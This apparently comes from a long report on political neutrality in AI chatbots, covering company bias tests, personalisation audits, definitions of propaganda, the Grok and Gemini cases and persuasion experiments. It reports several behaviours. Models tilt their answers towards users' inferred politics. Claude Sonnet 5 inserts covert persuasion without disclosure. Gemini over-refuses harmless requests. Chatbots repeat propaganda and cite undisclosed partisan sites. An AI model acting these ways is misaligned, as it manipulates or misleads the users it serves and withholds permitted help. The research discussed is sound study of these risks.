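Anthropic has also rewarded Claude during training for certain character traits. One is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another is respecting "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which looks like an attempt to offset a left lean. A third is avoiding rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda. This third trait is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's wish that Claude make the best case for most viewpoints on request,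 since a campaign could print a good persuasive essay as an advertisement.

Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". The first describes neutrality in the model's aims, and the second rules out refusing to discuss political topics as a general way of staying neutral. OpenAI has since reorganised the document, apparently without changing much of its substance.

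Meta's aim of removing a left lean from Llama is more specific. A company can pursue such an aim neutrally if it wants the model to treat both sides the same, but not if it keeps adjusting the model until one party stops complaining.

### OpenAI's test

To check whether a model follows such rules, a company needs a way to score its answers against them. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, whose wording ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asked why the country was funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one asked why it didn't use the military to stop an invasion.

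The test penalised a model for:

- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as its own
- emphasising one side where several views are legitimate and the user had not asked for one side
- declining a political question without a good reason.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI gave worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reported that GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than its earlier models. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones. Biased answers usually presented opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

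That last result is hard to interpret because the two versions of a prompt differ in more than political slant. One immigration prompt objects to existing policy and the other proposes military action, so the liberal prompts may simply have been more provocative.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American Claude conversations touch on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate implies bias in fewer than 0.2% of political answers. That is still very low, but it depends on how much bias an answer needed before OpenAI counted it. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero, so it must have ignored small amounts.

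Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the test did not match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. His headline fairly describes part of the test. Several of the penalties concern how the model talks to users, such as whether it repeats a user's anger, and a model could avoid all of these while making factual errors.

### Anthropic's test

A month later, Anthropic published a test made of paired prompts that request the same kind of work from opposing sides, such as an essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and another for a Republican one. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. It separately recorded whether an answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the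 model refused.

| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledged opposing views (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | Near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is not entirely fair, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably.

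Llama's score of 66% measures whether it helps both sides equally well, not which side it helps more. Llama could have favoured either side, so the score does not show that Meta failed to remove a left lean.

The same limitation explains how a model can do well on this test and badly on others. Most of the prompts ask for one side's case, so a model passes if it argues both sides equally well. It could still give only left-leaning arguments when a user asks an open question, as Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes did in the Washington Post's test.

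Newer Claude models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

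### Companies marking their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the rules, the test and the scoring instructions, and each used its own model as the main judge. A company in this position can get a flattering result without cheating, because it will naturally test for the faults it has already thought of and trained against. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test and to train its models, so a better score may partly reflect training on the evaluation itself.

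Anthropic took some steps to reduce the problem. It published the prompts and scoring instructions so that others can repeat the test, and it reported that two rivals scored higher than Claude. It also had GPT-5 score a sample of the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two judges that each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed less often, 85% of the time, but two models trained on similar text could miss the same kinds of slant.

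Outside checks are still small. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, examined Anthropic's later announcement that its 5.5 models had scored 99%. The site tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 36 of its own prompt pairs, and a judge from another company rated each model even-handed on at least 34. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model that failed 5% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in six.

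### Whether different users may get different answers

Another gap in the companies' tests is that they vary the prompt but not the user, even though real chatbots often have information about who is asking. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how models form an implicit picture of the user from details such as location and hobbies. Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules cover how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

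Some differences in how a model answers different users are easy to defend. A Texan who asks how to vote needs Texas's rules, and a 12-year-old needs simpler sentences than a lawyer. Both parties could accept those reasons. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly defends ChatGPT's personalisation settings on the grounds that they "don't change the facts" but adjust how ChatGPT communicates them.

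Under reflective neutrality, a model gives conservative answers to conservatives and liberal answers to liberals. This policy can pass several tests of neutrality, because the company need not want either party to win and it treats both parties' supporters alike. But users learn less about the arguments against their own views, usually without knowing that other people got a different answer. Neutrality between parties is therefore not enough to make a chatbot a good source of political information.

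Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, suggested to Fortune (2025) that a model could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Users would then get personalized answers by asking for them instead of by default.

### What ChatGPT told users before the 2026 midterms

The best evidence on personalisation in ordinary use comes from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last four days before the American midterm elections, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same kinds of political question through each person's own account, twice with personalisation on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to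 vote for.

The researchers asked ChatGPT each question twice under each setting, which let them separate the effect of memory from normal variation in its answers. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which were personalised.

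With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This is a little less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, too small for most readers to notice. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

Some answers shifted much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that leaned Democratic (−1.5) with memory off and a neutral one with memory on. Personalisation moved the Ohio answer towards the user's party and made it more balanced.

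The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and thinks the slant came from what the answers emphasised. That explanation is compatible with OpenAI's position that personalisation doesn't change the facts. But OpenAI counts selective emphasis as political bias in its test, so it can't consistently dismiss the effect as a matter of style.

These results are preliminary, and people who agree to install a browser extension may not be typical users. The effect of information about the user could also be larger than measured, because ChatGPT often has access to a person's name and approximate location even with memory off.

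A small shift matters more when a voter knows little else about a race. Requests for voting advice are rare. They made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in a pre-election sample, or roughly one in fifty of those about elections or voting. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, which get less publicity than Senate races.

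### Who gets an answer, and which one

Timoneda's audit, from September 2026, found much larger differences in how models answered different users, though its conditions made such differences more likely. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with models from six developers. Each user revealed a view on a topic over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges recorded whether the model took a side and scored its position, which for abortion ranged from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

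Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either. Anthropic would count many of these answers as good behaviour, so the audit is better read as a measure of how often models take a side. The table shows the abortion results for the four models whose position varied most clearly with the user's politics.

| Model | Took no side (%) | Lowest average score for any group of users | Highest average score |
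|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 0.07 | 4.05 |

When users were strongly liberal, GPT-5.5 answered that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the midpoint. Google's Gemma 4 never took a side. Claude Opus 4.8 took a side in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Those answers were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with conservatives. But it still treated the two sides differently, and Anthropic's paired prompts cannot detect this because they do not give the user a political identity.

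An average over all users can hide these patterns, because a model that gives liberals and conservatives the answers each group prefers could still average 5 on the abortion scale.

Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, to check whether the models that held back on abortion could adapt to a user at all. All six shifted towards the user's taste, so the restraint on abortion probably came from how developers had trained the models. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers whoever asked. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. It also adjusted its answers on gun control to users who had only discussed abortion, which suggests it had inferred their other political views.

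The two audits probably differ so much because of how much information the models had about users. Timoneda's users explained their views over several messages and then demanded a verdict, whereas the Princeton volunteers asked ordinary questions and ChatGPT could draw only on its memory of them. Timoneda also tested the leading commercial models through their APIs, while Claude's public website adds a system prompt that discourages unsolicited opinions, so its visitors may see fewer of these answers. Still, *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted to users who never stated their ideology, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

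Voting-advice services such as Smartvote show that personal political advice can be fair, because everyone answers the same published questions. A chatbot could do something similar when a user states her priorities and asks which candidate shares them. She would then know what the recommendation was based on, which she would not if the chatbot had guessed her party from earlier conversations.

For factual questions, an evaluator can run the swap test by changing the user instead of the request. If a Republican and a Democrat both ask about voter identification laws, the answers they get can differ in length, tone and the state rules they describe. But both users should learn that impersonation is very rare and that researchers found no significant drop in turnout.

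## What would make an aligned model a propaganda tool

A chatbot can favour one party without being a propaganda tool, just as a newspaper columnist can. People disagree about what else propaganda requires, mainly about whether it requires a propagandist.

### Definitions with and without intent

Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* (1986) defines propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" for the propagandist's purposes. It distinguishes this from ordinary persuasion, which is meant to meet the needs of both sides. A doctor who talks a patient into taking a medicine is persuading, because the patient is supposed to benefit too.

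The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the term "propaganda" more broadly in *Propaganda* (1962). He included the organised campaigns of governments and parties, but also "sociological propaganda", in which a society spreads its outlook through films, advertising and schools without anyone planning it. For example, an American film director might advertise the American way of life while only wanting to tell a love story.

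The philosopher Jason Stanley also doesn't treat intent as necessary for propaganda. *How Propaganda Works* (2015) focuses mainly on messages that people present as serving an ideal, such as objectivity, but that tend to undermine it. The speaker can be sincere, and the message can even be true.

Taken together, these definitions suggest four conditions for calling a model a propaganda tool in the full sense:

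- a person or organisation has a political aim
- they deliberately shape the model's answers to serve that aim
- the answers avoid or weaken users' own judgement, for example by hiding the aim or leaving out facts
- the answers reach many people.

Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda requires a political aim and deliberate shaping, while Ellul's sociological propaganda and Stanley's definition do not. Without those two conditions, any popular chatbot with an unacknowledged slant is a propaganda tool, but so are many films and school textbooks. The term then covers both a slant that a company failed to notice and one that a government ordered. The difference matters because the company may well correct the slant when researchers point it out, while the government won't.

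Requiring intent has a drawback too, since a company could escape the charge of propaganda by never measuring its model's slant, so it is fairer to judge what a company does once it knows. If a company has good evidence of a slant and could correct it, but keeps it because it likes the political result, it now intends the slant.

Open advocacy is not propaganda in this sense. If a political party's chatbot identifies itself as the party's and argues for the party's tax plan, users can judge the argument accordingly. But accurate statements can still be propaganda. Ellul thought modern propaganda worked best with true facts, which a propagandist can select and interpret to suit the cause.

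The table applies the four conditions to the best-known cases.

| Case | Political aim | Deliberate shaping | Avoids users' judgement | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Probably | Yes | Barely, as users noticed at once | Wide but brief |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Partly | Of its tone, probably not of the posts | No | Wide but brief |
| Grok's answers after Musk's complaints | Yes | Yes | Partly | Wide |
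| Google's image generator | Disputed | Of variety, not of false history | Partly | Wide but brief |
| Chinese models on Chinese politics | Yes, the state's | Yes | Yes, when they reframe events | Wide |
| Western assistant with an unintended lean | No good evidence | No good evidence | Sometimes | Wide |

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. In May 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites questions about baseball and sinus treatments. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often claimed that white farmers there faced such persecution. A South African court had called the supposed genocide "clearly imagined" that February.

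xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which told it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock. Three months earlier, xAI had similarly blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

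Whoever changed the prompt in May probably had a political aim and certainly shaped the answers deliberately, even if xAI did not approve the change. But the attempt was too clumsy to bypass many people's judgement, because someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South African farmers will suspect that something is wrong.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed new instructions, in use for 16 hours, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Musk said Grok had also been too eager to please users. This explanation is plausible, because xAI had nothing to gain from a chatbot that praised Hitler. But telling a chatbot to be politically incorrect is a political choice, so xAI deliberately created the conditions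 for the posts, even though, as far as anyone knows, it did not want them.

Users soon discovered that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, such as whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought the behavior was probably unintended. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of the company or Musk. xAI then changed the prompt. The searches could have spread Musk's views to many users without anyone planning it.

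Musk's public complaints are better evidence of intent. In June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and wrote that he was working on it. In July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates, a subject he often raises. The New York Times asked successive versions a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had moved right by 11 July, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left.

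Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has well-known political views, and he had the model changed until it gave an answer he preferred. Musk would say that he was correcting errors, and he did so in public, which propagandists usually avoid. But a user who asked Grok about threats to civilisation would not learn from the answer that Musk had objected to the previous one. The overall effect on Grok's politics seems limited, since Grok 4.3 takes conservative positions on only some subjects.

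### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms and of America's founders as people of colour. Users also reported that it refused requests to draw white people but accepted the same requests for other groups. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people within weeks of its launch and began to restore the feature that August.

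Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, said Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Critics called Google's pictures of an ethnically diverse Nazi army propaganda, and the pictures partly fit two of the conditions. Google deliberately shaped them, and its generator appears to have added words about ethnicity to users' requests without showing users the additions. But there is no sign that Google wanted anyone to believe that Hitler's army was diverse, and the mistake served no political aim.

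The intended behaviour is harder to judge than the mistake. An image generator asked for a doctor has to draw someone of some ethnicity, and varying the ethnicity is a reasonable way to serve people in many countries. A rule to do this would be much closer to propaganda if a company hid it in the hope of changing users' attitudes to race.

### Models built under Chinese rules

Chinese models' answers about Chinese politics fit the definition best. The state has written its political aim into law, companies must shape their models to pass the state's approval test, and hundreds of approved services reach the public. Companies don't need to share the aim to carry it out, because fear of losing a licence is enough.

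Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but when it describes tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a parade, nothing in the answer would lead them to check. As Alibaba's models came to refuse less and promote the official account more, they moved from censorship towards propaganda in the usual sense.

This judgement applies only to the models' answers about Chinese politics. Nobody has shown how many people those answers persuade, but an attempt to persuade can be propaganda even if it fails.

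### A Western assistant with an unintended lean

GPT-5.5 leans left on American politics, which could affect many people. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). An answer that gives only the arguments against the death penalty can also weaken the judgement of a reader who takes it for a neutral summary.

However, there is no good evidence that OpenAI intended this result. Its published rules require objectivity, and the training text and raters' preferences could produce a lean that nobody planned. So GPT-5.5 might count as a propaganda tool under Ellul's or Stanley's definition, but not under Jowett and O'Donnell's, which requires intent.

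OpenAI has published a test for political bias and reports lower bias scores for newer models, which a company would not do if it wanted to keep its models' left lean. A critic could fairly reply that OpenAI has had years to correct the lean, because researchers have reported it since at least 2023. The verdict would change if a company accepted Hagendorff's argument that the lean is morally right and kept it for that reason without telling users.

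### How well models persuade when told to

Researchers have tested how much chatbots change political opinions, but most instructed the model to persuade. Those experiments show what a propagandist could do with a model, but not what alignment training does by itself.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. In it, 19 models argued for positions on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

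The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the more persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

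Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist could therefore get most of the effect from accurate claims, which supports Ellul's view that propaganda can work through facts.

Experiments on elections gave similar results. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) adds that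 about a third of the shift lasted and that the effect fell by more than half when the models could not use facts. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not apply to a model whose aim is hidden.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, secretly instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. Each of 299 Americans used one of these versions to learn about obscure topics and divide a city's budget. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut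 public safety's by 6.6. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as the others.

That last finding is troubling because it suggests that noticing a slant does not protect people from it. But it comes from a small experiment in which participants were not assigned at random to notice the bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion stated in its title. People also have less reason to resist advice about an imaginary budget than about a party they have supported for years.

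Newer models are more persuasive than trained people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, apparently because they could produce far more factual claims in the time available. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims. Five to ten months later, though, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

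### Covert persuasion in everyday use

An owner who secretly changes a chatbot's instructions cannot make people sit through a political argument. To test how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

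The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey item as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated shifts were 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw basic income mentioned. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because users who received a covert argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users were also slightly more likely to think the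 chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The study by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence against the fear that an owner could quietly shift public opinion with a few lines of hidden text, but it tested only one restrained method. An owner could instead change the answers to political questions that users ask, as happened with Grok's answer about threats to Western civilisation, and would not have to wait for a chance to bring up politics. A company could also train the model to be more persuasive, which the study did not try. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

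Whether an aligned model becomes a propaganda tool also depends on competition. An American who finds one chatbot biased can switch to another, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid obvious slant. Someone in China has much less choice, since every approved service has to follow the same rules.

### How models influence people when answering normally

Experiments in which nobody told the model to persuade are more relevant to alignment training. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the policies of the 2024 presidential candidates, then Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less supportive of him, while Biden's supporters did not change significantly.

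In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found that the models declined to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. Three base models favoured Biden less than their aligned versions did, which adds to the evidence that alignment training can strengthen a political lean.

A lean that nobody seems to have planned may have influenced voters. Potter and colleagues could not establish that the lean was responsible, though neutral voters shifted more when the answers favoured Biden more strongly. Participants might also have changed their minds because of something they learned about the policies, and voters are easier to persuade months before election day, when the experiment took place.

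Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence that a model's position matters. Voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes a study in which even accurate chatbot accounts of historical events, given in response to neutral questions, shifted readers' opinions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attributed the shift to slight differences in framing, which they traced to biases from training.

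This kind of influence is not necessarily harmful, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to tell good influence from bad using results from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before giving an opinion. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals from those polls with six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.

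The models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. This would be surprising if the models were simply pushing one party's views, although the polls and the models may share a lean. But deliberation had brought participants' opinions closer together, while opinions spread slightly further apart after conversations with the models. Many of the proposals also concerned AI chatbots or voting systems, on which people seldom have firm party loyalties.

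These experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots influence political opinions, though usually less than models instructed to persuade. None shows that the influence lasts for months. Most also asked people to discuss politics, which users rarely do on their own. Velez and colleagues classified only about 0.7% of the conversations on their platform as being about the 2026 midterm elections, even though it was an election year.

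### Refusing to write propaganda for others

If alignment training makes a model a safety agent, the model should refuse to help propagandists. In tests by Quelle and colleagues, the Claude models rarely promoted claims from foreign state-linked outlets without toning them down, but Ministral 14B nearly always did. An aligned model can therefore guard against foreign propaganda well or hardly at all, depending on its developer.

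Models can also repeat propaganda by accident when users ask about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests this by asking chatbots about false claims in circulation. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Companies had made their chatbots more willing to discuss the news, and the chatbots repeated more falsehoods as a result.

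Search engines may be worse than chatbots at handling foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. The comparison is imperfect, because NPR counted a chatbot as failing if it repeated a falsehood or accepted a false premise, but a search engine only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. This difference should have favoured the search engines, which makes the chatbots' result more impressive.

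Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and to decide when each should like or share a post. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. These company reports cover only the operations that were caught, so they can't show how often models refuse.

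In the persuasion experiments, researchers easily got models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to argue one side of a political question. That is fine if the reader knows who is arguing and why. But Velez and colleagues' chatbot ran partly on Claude Sonnet 5, which followed instructions to work arguments about basic income into unrelated conversations without revealing the purpose. Basic income is a fairly mild subject, and a model might refuse to do the same for a presidential candidate. Still, the refusals that protect people from a stranger's propaganda gave them little protection from whoever wrote the system prompt.

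A safeguard against propaganda should therefore check whether a message is deceptive, not which political position it supports. If a model wrote covert messages for one party but refused to write them for the other, its refusals would help the first party. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise a related worry about open persuasion. If both sides in a contest rely on the same few models, the companies that build them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

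### Partisan sites that pose as local news

A chatbot can also deliver propaganda that came from neither its developer nor its user. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to questions about the American midterm elections. The prompts involved 12 partisan websites that imitate local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the chatbots cited these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers and disclosed that a source was partisan in only one.

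| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8 |
| Copilot | 54.2 |
| Perplexity | 54.2 |
| Claude | 50.0 |
| Gemini | 41.7 |
| Meta AI | 37.5 |
| Grok | 29.2 |

One of the publications, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. Its rival, The Alaska Independent, belongs to American Independent Media. A voter could not learn this from either name, so an answer that names the site does little to warn them.

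The people behind these sites meet the conditions for propaganda, except perhaps reach, since few voters visit an unknown website. The chatbot gives their claims reach, and also credibility, because the claims appear in an answer from an assistant the user trusts. Jowett and O'Donnell describe the same technique in older media, where a propagandist plants a story with a respectable source and lets that source spread it.

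Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, so the gap need not reflect a preference in the models. It shows how an outside group can give a chatbot's answers a political slant by publishing more than its opponents, without changing the chatbot's training.

NewsGuard chose prompts that involved the sites, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the ranking is also rough. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The audit did not measure whether the citations changed anyone's vote.

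A separate NPR investigation makes the finding more credible. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of the answers, about half, cited sites in a network that poses as local news and promotes Democrats. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT was asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the site.

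*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. So companies can reduce the problem without refusing election questions. A chatbot could check who publishes a site before relying on it, and tell the user when it cannot find out. In the Michigan case, telling the reader that the Beacon had written about nobody except McCann would have let them judge the recommendation.

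## Government rules on ideological neutrality in AI

The United States government has responded to political slant in AI by setting conditions for the models that federal agencies buy and by proposing to treat hidden slant in models sold to the public as consumer deception. The purchasing rules are easier to defend because a government can choose its own tools much as any other customer can. When it tells companies how their chatbots should answer everyone else, it risks imposing its own politics in the name of neutrality.

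### What federal agencies may buy

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

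DEI is the only dogma Trump named. His definition covers some things that few people would want in a factual tool, such as "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". But it also covers the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. An official could therefore read a fair summary of research on hiring discrimination as either neutral or dogmatic. Trump's examples of biased AI are also all of left-leaning bias, including pictures that changed the race of America's founders, which Google's image generator had produced, and a chatbot that wouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

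The neutrality principle applies only to bias that developers intend. A developer would not violate it if a model leaned left solely because of its training text, but a slanted answer to a factual question could still violate the truth-seeking principle.

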